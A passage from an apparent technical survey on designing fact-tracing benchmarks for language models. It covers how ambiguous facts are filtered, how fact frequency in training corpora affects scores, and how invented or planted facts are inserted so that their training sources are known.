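For the BEAR dataset, Wiland and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by removing it. They started from KAMEL's 234 relations and dropped two-thirds of them by hand, leaving 78. The commonest reasons were:

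- too few objects with enough facts to balance the answers
- facts that change over time, such as where someone lives
- incomplete lists of objects in Wikidata, such as the materials an object is made of
- relations that are too broad for one template, such as "country", which Wikidata uses for ships, websites and technical standards as well as places

They then sampled the remaining facts so that each object in a relation is the answer equally often, which means a model gains no advantage by always giving the most common answer.

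### How the TrackStar study filtered its facts

Chang and colleagues also removed ambiguous facts instead of scoring sets of answers. Their procedure had two stages. The first produced a large collection of usable facts:

1. They took the 2.3 million facts in KILT's version of T-REx and matched them by name to the 11.1 million in the original, keeping only unambiguous matches.
2. They dropped every fact with several right objects. France's borders go at this step, because France has more than one neighbour.
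3. They dropped nine relation types that they judged ambiguous or noisy. Among these are the relations for what kind of thing something is, what it belongs to as a part, which administrative region it lies in and where a person lives.

This left 1.2 million facts in 97 relations. In the second stage, they drew the 5,415 test queries from this collection:

4. They sorted the facts into six groups by how often the subject and object appear together in the training corpus, and drew up to 1,000 from each group.
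5. Within each group, they allowed at most 25 facts with the same relation and object, such as "country" and "USA". They also allowed at most 100 facts with the same object, 100 with the same relation, and 100 that all three of their models answered wrongly.

The caps make it much harder to score well by giving common answers. In a group of 1,000 queries, "USA" can be the right answer to at most 100. But the procedure doesn't remove answers that a model could guess from the subject's name. For example, one remaining query is about the country of origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra. The model answered "Germany", and TrackStar's top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

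The last cap also changes the mix of right and wrong answers. The largest model answers only 32.4% of the full collection correctly but about 71% of the test queries. All three models can have missed at most 600 of the test queries, so a smaller model got at least 992 of the largest model's 1,592 misses right. Some of these are probably ambiguous queries, because two models can easily choose different right answers.

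### What the filters missed

Chang and colleagues looked more closely at the 1,592 wrong answers. For each one, they made the model's own answer the target, retrieved ten passages from the web corpus C4 with TrackStar, and used their entailment model to check whether any of them supported it. For 28.5% of the queries, at least one did. Many of these answers turned out to be right:

| Query | Listed answer | Model's answer | Problem |
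|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais works as | comedian | actor | He is both |
| Victoria Park is located in the country | Australia | United Kingdom | Both countries have one |
| City is located in the country | Finland | United States | "City" doesn't identify a place |

Each query probably passed the filters for a different reason. The filter for several right objects only works if the data list several, so Gervais's entry presumably had just one occupation. A query about the cast of *Happily Divorced* also passed, with Fran Drescher as the answer, although a sitcom has more than one actor. The two Victoria Parks presumably have separate Wikidata entries, each with one country, so a filter that checks one entity at a time would miss the ambiguity. If both parks were in the data, comparing the wording of the prompts would catch it, because the same question would have different answers. The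 software wrongly treated the common noun "city" as a name. The top passage for that query was about Many, a town in Louisiana, and the entailment model classified it as support for "United States".

The 28.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the entailment model wrongly accepts some passages. It accepted about 1,130 passages, 7.1% of those retrieved. If 13% of them were errors, as in Chang and colleagues' hand check, removing those roughly 147 passages would lower the 28.5% by at most nine points. The error rate could be higher than 13% here, because fewer passages support a wrong answer than a right one.

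When Chang and colleagues published the retrieved passages, they checked the wrong answers by hand and removed clearly ambiguous queries and answers that didn't fit the template, such as a repeated sentence. This left 966 of 1,593 (the count differs by one from the figure above), so about 39% of the apparent errors were unsuitable for studying why a model gets facts wrong.

These problems affect the main comparison of tracing methods less, because it uses the listed answer as the target. A method tracing "Victoria Park" and "Australia" can use the country even if the name is ambiguous. The scores hardly depend on whether the model answered correctly. BM25's MRR was 0.591 for facts that the largest model got right and 0.593 for those it got wrong, and TrackStar's scores were 0.358 and 0.379, respectively.

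### The cost of filtering

Stricter filters would remove more of these cases, but the remaining facts would be less like the ones people ask about. The first stage of Chang and colleagues' procedure already removed about half of KILT's facts. The filters remove questions about which countries border France, what kind of thing something is and where someone lives, all of which a person might well ask. Poerner and colleagues' filters remove most questions about nationality and native language, even though a model that can guess the answer may also know it.

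Dropping facts with several listed objects is also likely to affect well-documented subjects most. Wikidata lists two languages for Barack Obama, so a filter would drop the question about his languages. A less famous person who also speaks two languages may have only one listed, and the filter would keep that question. It therefore keeps some facts with incomplete lists, where a right answer is most likely to be scored as wrong.

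A tracing benchmark could keep more of these facts by borrowing from KAMEL. It could accept any listed object as correct when deciding whether the model has learned the fact, then trace each object separately with its own labelled sentences. The fact that Germany borders nine countries would become nine queries, and a model that answered "Denmark" would count as knowing it. But if the knowledge base lists Ricky Gervais only as a comedian, a model that correctly gave another of his occupations would still be marked wrong.

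## How often a fact occurs in the training data

Some facts appear in a handful of a model's training documents, others in hundreds of thousands. This count affects whether the model learns the fact, roughly when it does, and how many correct documents a tracing method can find. A benchmark that doesn't separate rare facts from common ones can make one method look better than another because of which facts it contains.

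### Counting documents that mention both entities

Fact frequency is the number of documents in a corpus that mention both the subject and the object of a triple. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used this count to study question answering in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question asking which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find the names, they ran DBpedia Spotlight, the entity linker used to build T-REx, over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

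Chang and colleagues also counted the passages that mention both of a fact's entities, but they used string matching instead of entity linking. A C4 passage counts if it contains at least one known name of each entity, ignoring case. The counts range from zero to about a million, out of 365 million passages.

Both versions overcount, for the same reason that distant supervision mislabels sentences. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 trivia questions and read one counted document for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. Counting the first two groups as correct, they report a precision of about 60%. The precision for a single triple is probably between 33% and 60%, because trivia questions often combine several clues. For example, a document that names the architect of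 the Chrysler Building doesn't contain enough information to answer a question that also describes the building as the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, but it does state who designed it.

String matching adds errors when entities share a name. "Buffalo" can mean the city or its football team, the Buffalo Bills. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia and compared searches by entity with searches by string. As the searches returned more text, the precision of string search fell to as low as 27%, while that of entity search stayed above 97%.

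The same study shows how string matching undercounts mentions, since it can miss text that refers to the Bills as "the team" or "their". Of the 400 million mentions that Gottesman and colleagues found, 115 million came from hyperlinks and 203 million from the entity linker. At least 82 million, a fifth of the total, therefore came only from software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. This affects document counts less than sentence counts, because a page that says "the team" usually gives the name somewhere. The missed mentions may also matter less for learning, since the models in the study learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly.

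A fact's frequency also depends on the unit of text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when its subject and object occur in the same sentence, although it doesn't require the sentence to state the relation. Kandpal and colleagues would count a long biography that mentions Dante at the top and Florence near the end, but *From Data to Knowledge* might not. The same fact can therefore have a frequency of 50 in one study and a much higher frequency in another.

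### Popularity as a substitute

Counting how often a fact occurs requires access to the training data and a lot of computation, so many studies use the popularity of an entity instead. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples in 16 relations, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They chose page views because these are easy to look up, while corpus counts need either massive computation or noisy shortcuts. They also wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model knows the answer, which rules out any measure that involves the object.

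Page views predict accuracy. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model tested and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation also varied by relation. Accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high regardless of popularity, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to clues in the question, such as the form of a name.

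Popularity has a serious flaw for fact tracing because it describes only one of a fact's two entities. All the facts about a famous person get the same score, including those that hardly any document mentions. Kandpal and colleagues tested single-entity measures with corpus counts. Across all their questions, accuracy correlated with the count of the question entity alone and with the count of the answer entity alone. Among questions whose two entities occurred together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. The single counts had correlated with accuracy only because common entities also tend to occur together more often.

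The relationship between an entity's popularity and what a model knows about it also varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three popularity levels by their number of Wikidata statements. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47 while its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09 in all three groups.

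When the training corpus isn't public, counts from another corpus are a better substitute for tracing than page views, because they still cover the subject and object as a pair. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the counts in four web-based corpora, and 0.87 to 0.91 between those and Wikipedia. High rank correlations show only that the facts fall in a similar order, not how many documents in the private corpus contain a given fact.

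### More right answers make MRR easier and recall@10 harder

FTRACE has an average of 83 labelled proponents per query (masked versions included), against 2.5 in the T-REx test of Chang and colleagues. The effect on scores is easiest to see with a method that knows nothing. Suppose the pool contains 300 wrong answers, about as many as FTRACE mixes in with the labelled proponents of each query, and compare a random order with a perfect one:

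| | 3 labelled proponents | 83 labelled proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reciprocal rank, random order | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Expected hit rate@10, random order | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Expected recall@10, random order | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Recall@10, perfect order | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With 83 labelled proponents, shuffling the pool is enough for a reciprocal rank of 0.42, because more than one example in five is correct. The ceiling on recall@10 is then 10/83, or 0.12. With three labelled proponents, recall@10 can reach 1 but a random order almost never finds anything. So if one study reports an MRR of 0.4 on common facts and another reports 0.3 on rare ones, the method in the second study may be far better. (The real benchmark is less extreme, since a few very common facts raise the average of 83.)

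These effects come from the arithmetic of the metrics, but the number of documents per fact also changes how well the methods themselves work. Yu and colleagues showed this by varying that number and keeping everything else fixed. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented functions, each returning a constant value, and wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents about each function. They measured recall@N, on which a random order would score about 2% at every setting because the pool grows in proportion to the number of right answers.

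TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. The recall of EK-FAC, a gradient method that also estimates the curvature of the loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 still performed well because the function names are distinctive. Increasing the number of facts had a weaker effect than increasing the number of documents per fact.

The fall may occur partly because influence is spread over many repeated documents, so that each one gives only a weak signal. Akyürek and colleagues suggest this for sentences that resemble text the model had already seen. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall more to how the methods add up scores within a document, because a few tokens contain the evidence and the rest add noise. Their results support this. At 50 documents per fact, with an equal number of distracting documents worded like the queries, a plain gradient dot product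 had a recall of 0.01. Using the log-odds loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised it to 1.00. Gradient methods can therefore trace common facts, at least in small collections of invented facts.

### Models tend to learn common facts earlier

The facts that mT5 learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many labelled proponents as those it learned in fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues expected this, because a model should learn frequently mentioned facts first. They warn that it is hard to control when a model learns a fact without also changing other statistics.

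Their results show how misleading a direct comparison of the two groups could be. These are the MRRs with the fine-tuned model, in percent:

| Method | Facts learned in fine-tuning | Facts learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 64.2 |
| Hidden representations | 64.3 | 51.2 |

TracIn gains 16 points from one group to the other and the method based on hidden representations loses 13, so their ranking reverses. This could be because of when the model learned the facts, but the number of labelled proponents or a different mix of relations could also explain it. The baseline that only matches the answer barely changes, though it should have gained more if the typical fact had 2.5 times as many proponents. This suggests that the extra proponents belong mostly to a few very common facts.

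Later work supports the link between how often a fact occurs and when a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints of a model in several languages. The more often a fact occurred, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this relationship appeared early in pretraining and then grew stronger. But the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained also forgot frequent facts more often during training. A model can learn a common fact, forget it and learn it again, so the fact may not have a single learning date that a benchmark can use.

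Models often don't learn rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and GPT-3 got 19%. The models of Gottesman and colleagues got 66% right on PopQA questions whose entities often occur together, but 7.4% overall. A benchmark that keeps only the facts a model answers correctly, as FTRACE does, will lose most of its rare facts, and guessable ones are likely to be overrepresented among those left.

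A retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They deleted every counted document for 100 questions at each level of frequency, about 30% of C4 in total, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model had done badly on them too. So when a model answers a rare question correctly, the few documents that mention both entities aren't necessarily the reason.

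### What TrackStar retrieved at each frequency

The six frequency buckets in the sample of Chang and colleagues each cover a power of ten:

| Passages that mention both entities | Facts sampled |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 415 |

The top bucket had only 415 facts left after the limits on repeated answers and relations. The sample excludes facts with a count of zero. The design ensures that rare and common facts are both well represented, so an average over all 5,415 queries doesn't describe the facts in T-REx as a whole.

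They then classified the ten passages that TrackStar ranked highest for each query by whether the passage stated the fact according to the entailment model, mentioned both entities without stating it, mentioned only one, or mentioned neither. For facts with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, close to 40% of the retrieved passages stated the fact and another 40% matched at least part of an entity's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

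If only three passages in C4 state a fact, at most three of the top ten can do so, so the share can't exceed 30% however good the method is. This limit explains part of the rise from the rarest bucket to the middle ones. It is more surprising that the share of passages that state the fact or match its entities drops above 10,000 occurrences, since suitable passages should be abundant there.

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations, which they didn't test separately. One is errors in the data, such as a query that asks which country "City" is located in. The counting method makes this worse, because every passage containing the word "city" matches the subject. A bad query can therefore get a very high count and land in the bucket of most common facts, which has only 415 queries and so fewer good ones to outweigh it.

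The other explanation is saturation, since the model learns common facts, such as that Munich is in Germany, early in training. The same paper has some evidence of this. One training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.32 percentage points when the model already answered correctly, and by 1.10 points when it didn't. But the effect on retrieval looks small. TrackStar's MRR was only 0.02 lower for facts the model got right, and Gecko, which doesn't use the model's gradients, had a gap of 0.03. Saturation may still be part of the explanation, because these results split facts by whether the model got them right, not by frequency, and the most common facts may be much more saturated than the average correct answer. Removing the common nouns by hand and rescoring the top buckets, once with the usual loss and once with the log-odds loss, would show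 how much each cause contributes.

### Reporting scores by frequency

Which of two methods has the higher average score can depend on the mix of rare and common facts in the benchmark. Suppose method A has an MRR of 0.30 on rare facts and 0.40 on common ones, and method B has 0.20 and 0.60. With equal numbers of each, B averages 0.40 and A averages 0.35. If 80% of the facts are rare, A averages 0.32 and B averages 0.28. Benchmark builders should publish the score and number of queries for each frequency bucket, and state which mix of facts any overall average represents.

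Each bucket also needs its own reference scores, since the best and worst possible scores change with the number of labelled proponents. The simplest are the scores of a random ranking and a perfect one, as in the table above. Recall@N is better than recall@10 when some facts have more than ten labelled proponents. The results for each bucket should also include the model's accuracy, because a low tracing score on rare facts is hard to interpret if the model doesn't know them.

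The counts are worth checking, especially the highest ones, where reading a few dozen queries by hand would probably expose most of the common nouns. The number of labelled proponents in the pool is also worth reporting separately from the fact's frequency in the training corpus. In the T-REx test of Chang and colleagues, a fact that occurs in 100,000 C4 passages may have only two labelled Wikipedia sentences. The C4 count indicates how well the model is likely to know the fact, and the number of labelled sentences determines how hard it is to score well. Anyone comparing facts from different stages of training should match the two groups on both.

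## Inserting invented facts so that the source is known

Real facts make weak tests partly because we can't rule out that the model saw them before. Inventing the facts solves this problem. If no document outside the benchmark states a fact, a model that answers correctly must have learned it from the inserted examples. The examples also need no separate labeling, because whoever writes them knows which facts each one states.

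### Numbered entities in FTRACE-Synth

Akyürek and colleagues built the synthetic half of FTRACE from 5,000 entities that have numbers instead of names. Each entity has four forms, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman ones, so the fourth entity can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". They linked the entities at random through 37 relations from T-REx to produce 50,000 facts. Each relation has two wordings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is".

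Every training example states two facts, as many T-REx sentences do, and hides one entity from each. Here is one example with the query it should help answer:

| | Text with gaps | Missing entities |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | entity-MMCLXXIV is the official language of ___, CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of ___ | 3082-entity, entity-MMMCCC |
| Query | entity-3300 was written in ___ | entity-CMXCVII |

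MMMCCC is 3300 and CMXCVII is 997, so the second half of the training example states the queried fact. But the BM25 software in this study split text at spaces, which leaves the example and the query with no words in common. The example also hides entity 3300 and shows entity 997, while the query does the reverse.

The queries cover 5,000 of the facts, each in two forms. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards, with any of the four forms of the right entity counting as correct.

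Some of the remaining 19% may come from the way the facts were generated. Each entity is the subject of about ten facts. If the relations were drawn independently, about 22% of the queries would have a second right answer, because another of the subject's facts would use the same relation. A model that had learned every fact and output one of the right answers at random would then give the expected answer about 88% of the time. A generator can prevent this by using each subject-relation pair at most once.

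Akyürek and colleagues then ranked examples for facts that the model had learned, using two random draws of 200 queries. All figures are percentages:

| Method | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 36.5 | 30.4 | 2.45 |
| BM25 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 4.20 |
| Hidden representations | 99.6 | 97.1 | 7.83 |
| TracIn | 100.0 | 99.5 | 8.02 |

BM25 had the highest MRR on the real facts, but on the invented facts it trails both methods that use the model. The near-perfect scores are again upper limits, because the pool held only the labelled proponents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the right answer and 100 random examples of any kind. At least 29% of the pool was correct, so a random order would put about three correct examples in the top ten.

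### Why the proponents number about 124

TracIn's precision and recall imply 124 proponents per fact, twice the 62 that Akyürek and colleagues state. The other rows of the table also imply 124, so a misprint in one figure can't explain the discrepancy.

The size of the training set supports the higher number. It has 3,190,000 examples with two facts each, which makes 6,380,000 statements of 50,000 facts, or about 128 per fact. Counting each example towards only one of its two facts gives about 64 per fact, so the published 62 probably comes from counting that way.

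The 64 also has a natural origin. A fact can be written with four forms of its subject, four forms of its object and two wordings of the relation, and either entity can be the missing one, which makes $4\times4\times2\times2=64$ versions. With 50,000 facts, that is 3.2 million versions, almost exactly the size of the training set. The researchers probably wrote one example for every version of every fact and added a version of some other fact to each. A fact would then appear about 64 times in its own examples and about 64 times as the added fact. (The paper doesn't describe this step, so it is an inference from the totals.)

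With 124 proponents, even a perfect ranking has a recall@10 of only 8.06%. TracIn is almost at this ceiling.

### What changed the order of the methods

Akyürek and colleagues credit the result to three factors they controlled: the model couldn't know the facts beforehand, no similar sentences in the pretraining data could share the influence, and the varied forms reduced word overlap. They changed all three at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

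BM25's MRR is ten points higher on the invented facts than on the real ones, so the ranking of methods changed because the others improved even more. The method based on hidden representations doesn't use gradients, so saturation can't explain its improvement. It may have benefited from the short, uniform texts and complete labels. For TracIn, the lack of saturation probably matters too, but the study doesn't test invented facts that the model already knew.

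BM25 relies on word overlap, so it is limited mainly by proponents that write the names differently from the query. If an example's 128 proponents use every combination of name forms equally often, one in 16, or about eight, repeats both names exactly as they appear in the query. BM25 got about five of its top ten right, which is roughly in line with that number.

Making BM25 also split words at hyphens is a small change that could close much of this gap. "entity-3300" and "3300-entity" would then both contain the word "3300". Names would match whenever the numerals were of the same kind, and about 32 proponents per query would repeat both, which should be enough to fill the top ten. mT5 splits text into pieces smaller than words, so the methods that use the model probably had this advantage already. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, so the 12-point gap in MRR is weak evidence that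 using the model helps.

The test is simple to rebuild for this purpose because the appendix lists all 37 pairs of templates. Rebuilding it may also be necessary, since the FTRACE dataset card on Hugging Face describes only the half with real facts.

### Planted wrong answers in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues inserted false facts about real entities. They started with prompts from ROME, an earlier study of editing facts in language models, and chose 20 entities that appear as answers, such as Italy. For each answer, they set aside a tenth of the prompts for testing. In half of the rest, they replaced the answer with a different entity, using the same replacement each time. One training example gives Canada as the origin of the cheese caciocavallo. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set has 5,473 examples, including about 62 false ones per entity.

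(The paper's list of replacements seems to have its two column headings swapped. It gives Canada as the original and Italy as the replacement, the reverse of the worked example. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *Counterfact*, has a similar case, in which a composer known for opera becomes known for "thriller". Read the other way round, the list also has 20 different originals instead of 17.)

After fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues gave the model each held-out prompt five times and kept only the prompts for which it gave the planted answer every time. For one of these, about where Pietro Ferrero died, the model answered Canada instead of Italy. A fact-tracing method gets credit for retrieving the planted examples behind this answer.

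The caciocavallo example counts as a proponent for the Ferrero query even though it doesn't mention Ferrero. The model learned to answer "Canada" when the correct answer is "Italy", and the labels mark the examples it learned this from. The task therefore tests influence more than fact tracing as defined earlier, since a reader couldn't learn where Ferrero died from any of these examples.

Jiao and colleagues say that replacing the entities breaks the word overlap that helps BM25. But the planted answer appears in both the query and the proponents, so the replacement itself doesn't reduce that overlap. The overlap is low because the subjects differ.

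They also ran the methods on real facts from FTRACE, with the same three models. That version has 10 supporting examples per fact and 5,000 unrelated ones. These are the MRRs on both tests:

| Method | Planted, Pythia-1B | Planted, Llama-3.2-1B | Planted, Llama-3.1-8B | Real, Pythia-1B | Real, Llama-3.2-1B | Real, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.850 |
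| Hidden representations | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 | 0.231 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Normalised gradients | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.465 |

As in FTRACE, BM25 scores about the same on both kinds of facts, and the methods that use the model do far better on the planted ones. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines on their new test. Their results support this for normalised gradients, but on the 8-billion-parameter model the plain dot product scores far below BM25. Hidden representations, which they class as a baseline, score almost the same as normalised gradients on that model.

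Methods may also score well on the planted test just by matching the answer. A gradient method needs a target answer, which here is presumably the planted one. All the planted examples for Chicago have the answer "Cairo", so a method that retrieves everything with that answer finds the right group by the answer alone. Gradient methods tend to do this, and FTRACE counts it as an error. Matching the answer brings in the wrong planted examples only for Canada, Microsoft and Rome, the three replacements that each stand in for two different entities. A baseline that only matches the answer, like the one in FTRACE, would show how much of the scores this explains, but Jiao and colleagues didn't include one.

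The query sets are also small, with 66 queries for Pythia, 36 for the smaller Llama model and 115 for the larger one. On the 36 queries, EK-FAC had an MRR of 0.881 and normalised gradients had 0.839. That difference would disappear if normalised gradients moved the first proponent from second place to first on three queries.

Some of the neural methods' low scores on the real facts may come from errors in the labels. The dataset card for that version, *ftrace* on Hugging Face, shows a sentence listing countries where people speak Berber languages. Its 15 labels decode to 14 statements that one country borders another and one about Algeria's official language. The sentence states none of these facts, an error that can't occur with inserted facts because their source is known.

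### Fictional documents

Numbered entities and one-line prompts don't resemble the web pages that models learn from. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write longer documents about made-up events. They built the dataset to study how models memorise and did not rank attribution methods on it, but it has most of what a tracing benchmark needs.

GPT-4o wrote short premises for 100 events. Each prompt included some unusual words and a year to keep the events different. The model then expanded each premise into a sheet of people, places and other details. From every sheet it wrote documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Finally, it wrote questions about each document, with answers that are usually short phrases from the text.

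Every question has an identifier that names its event and its source document, so a builder could label that document as the proponent. But several documents can describe the same event. A question from a corporate document about the "Ring of Silence Protocol" and one from an encyclopedia entry about a "sound-absorbing moat" both have the answer Lake Ypsilon. Retrieving the encyclopedia entry for the corporate question might be correct, but it would count as wrong under these labels. Labelling every document about the event would include some that don't mention the lake. The builder would need a list of the facts each document states.

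Li and colleagues used fabricated encyclopedia articles to test attribution. They continued the pretraining of existing chat models on the articles and on reworded versions of them, but kept the test questions and answers out of the training text. Each article has five questions with short answers. The original article and any rewording that preserves its facts count as correct sources, while decoys that lack those facts count as wrong. Their "Recall@k" is a hit rate, since it only requires one correct version in the top $k$.

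These decoys are the hardest distractors in any of the designs here, because a method that matches only the subject will rank them as high as the real source. Most distractors in DATE-LM are about something else.

Yu and colleagues go furthest in making the facts unfamiliar. In one of their tasks, each fact is about tokens they added to the model's vocabulary, so the model has no earlier associations with them. In another, the documents teach arbitrary rules. Unlike the FTRACE comparison, they also change one property of the corpus at a time.

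### A procedure for inserting facts

These designs suggest an order of work for a new benchmark:

1. **Choose the names.** Numbers and new tokens guarantee novelty, but the resulting text is unlike ordinary prose and gives word matching an unusually clean signal. Plausible names make more natural documents, although a model may guess a nationality or language from them. Real names with false facts have a different problem, because the model's existing knowledge competes with the planted answer. The larger Llama model gave the planted answer to only 43.6% of the held-out prompts in DATE-LM, and the two smaller models to about 10%.

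2. **Assign the answers at random.** This keeps the model from guessing an answer from the name or deriving it from another fact. Each subject and relation should have one answer. Each answer should also belong to several subjects, so that a method can't succeed by matching the answer alone.

3. **Write the paraphrases.** FTRACE-Synth has two wordings per relation, which a method can learn to match as fixed phrases. Five document styles give more variety. A language model can write them cheaply, but it repeats itself: Kirchenbauer and colleagues still found many duplicate questions after careful prompting, and suspect that the documents overlap between events. Removing duplicates needs to cover answers as well as questions.

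4. **Control the overlap with the query.** The wording of the query should not appear in any of the documents. A builder can measure the remaining overlap by running BM25 twice, once splitting at spaces and once into smaller pieces, and publishing both scores. The distractors should include texts with the same subject but a different fact, the same answer with a different subject, and the same relation between other entities.

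5. **Set the number of copies.** One document per fact gives a clean label, but the model may not learn the fact from it. With 124 proponents the model learns well, but even a random order gets a high MRR. A benchmark can include several levels, for example 1, 10 and 50 documents, and report recall@N for each.

6. **Decide when to insert the documents.** Fine-tuning on invented facts alone is cheapest, and FTRACE-Synth does this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed 5% fiction into batches of ordinary web text, after finding that shares of 50% and 100% led the models to memorise the documents word for word without learning to use the facts elsewhere. Inserting facts into a full pretraining run would be most realistic. At the scale of a trillion tokens, though, the share of fiction could fall to 0.0005% or less, and they leave open whether a model would still learn anything from it.

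7. **Test the model beforehand.** It should fail every query, in the same format as the final test. An open question makes this easy to check, as mT5's score of zero shows. Multiple choice does not: in *FictionalQA*, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the right one of four answers 32% of the time before training, partly because some of the wrong options were obviously wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had GPT-4o try each question without the document, and left out of their tests the questions it could answer.

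8. **Train a control model.** It gets the same training without the invented facts, and any query that it answers with the invented answer should be dropped. In DATE-LM, Pythia gave planted answers to 9.1% of the held-out prompts, but it gave them to 2.3% even without the planted data. Up to a quarter of its apparent successes might therefore have nothing to do with the inserted examples. For the larger Llama model the figures were 43.6% and 1.9%, so the problem almost disappears.

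Leaving out only some of the facts can make the last check stricter. In *FictionalQA*, accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events left out of training as on questions about events included in it, so a right answer after training doesn't by itself show that the model learned that particular fact.

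## Whether invented facts are learned like real ones

Invented facts give reliable labels, but a ranking of tracing methods on them is useful only if it also holds for real facts. Gradient methods depend on how the model learned a fact, so if the model learns invented facts differently, these methods could trace them well and still fail on real ones.

A real fact may appear in thousands of differently worded documents throughout pretraining, and the people and places it involves also appear in other documents. An invented fact usually appears in a few documents that are repeated many times in a short fine-tuning run, and its names may occur nowhere else. Researchers have measured how these differences affect learning, but there is much less evidence on how they affect tracing, so claims about which tracing methods each difference favours are mostly inference.

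### Forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, injected invented facts during pretraining. (Hoyeon Chang, the first author, is not the Chang who led the TrackStar study.) They had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate checkpoints, and added the passages to the ordinary batches. Forty passages each appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, with identical wording. Another forty followed the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last forty appeared once.

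The model had to supply the last phrase of 15 test sentences for each passage. Five repeated the passage word for word, five paraphrased it, and five required combining several of its sentences. The probability of the correct phrase jumped after each exposure to the passage, then fell until the next exposure. Repeating a passage verbatim produced larger jumps on all three kinds of test than rewording it, but also faster forgetting. By step 2,000, the gains from repeated and reworded passages were similar.

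To measure forgetting, let $\ell_0$ be the log probability of the phrase before the first exposure and $\ell(t)$ its value $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last one. The share of the gain that the model retains is

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_0}{\ell(0)-\ell_0},\qquad R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The second formula is the line that Hoyeon Chang and colleagues fitted. (They don't give the base of the logarithm, but only base ten fits their other figures.) With $a=0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the values of $a$ for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from a checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens:

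| Test sentence | Identical text, 10 times | Reworded text, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If the lines continued, the whole gain would vanish after roughly 90 to 760 billion tokens, depending on the column and row. Knowledge of a fact whose mentions lie further apart could never accumulate, and the researchers suggest that this is why models fail to learn rare facts. This remains a hypothesis because they trained for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, after the injections ended, so the lines extend more than ten times beyond the data.

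Models also forget natural facts. During one stretch of training, the accuracy of Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained models fell by 5.2% on facts with more than 1,000 mentions and rose by 8% on facts with one to ten. The gain on rare facts doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because English Wikipedia has only a few billion tokens, so even its rarest facts recur well within 90 billion tokens of training.

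However, the injected facts appeared on an unusual schedule. With batches of about 4.2 million tokens, a fact injected every 100 steps appears as often as a real fact found in about 3,600 documents of a 1.5-trillion-token corpus. The real fact would keep recurring until training ended, but the injected one appeared only ten times.

Fine-tuning benchmarks are even more compressed, since the model rereads every document almost until the last step. This probably makes methods that compute gradients only on the finished model look better than they would in pretraining, because the finished model's weights still reflect all the documents in the pool. In pretraining, a document from an early batch may leave little trace in the final weights, yet a benchmark's labels would count it as much as a late one. The OLMo experiment can't confirm this, since it included no tracing methods and no real facts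 for comparison.

### Number and variety of mentions

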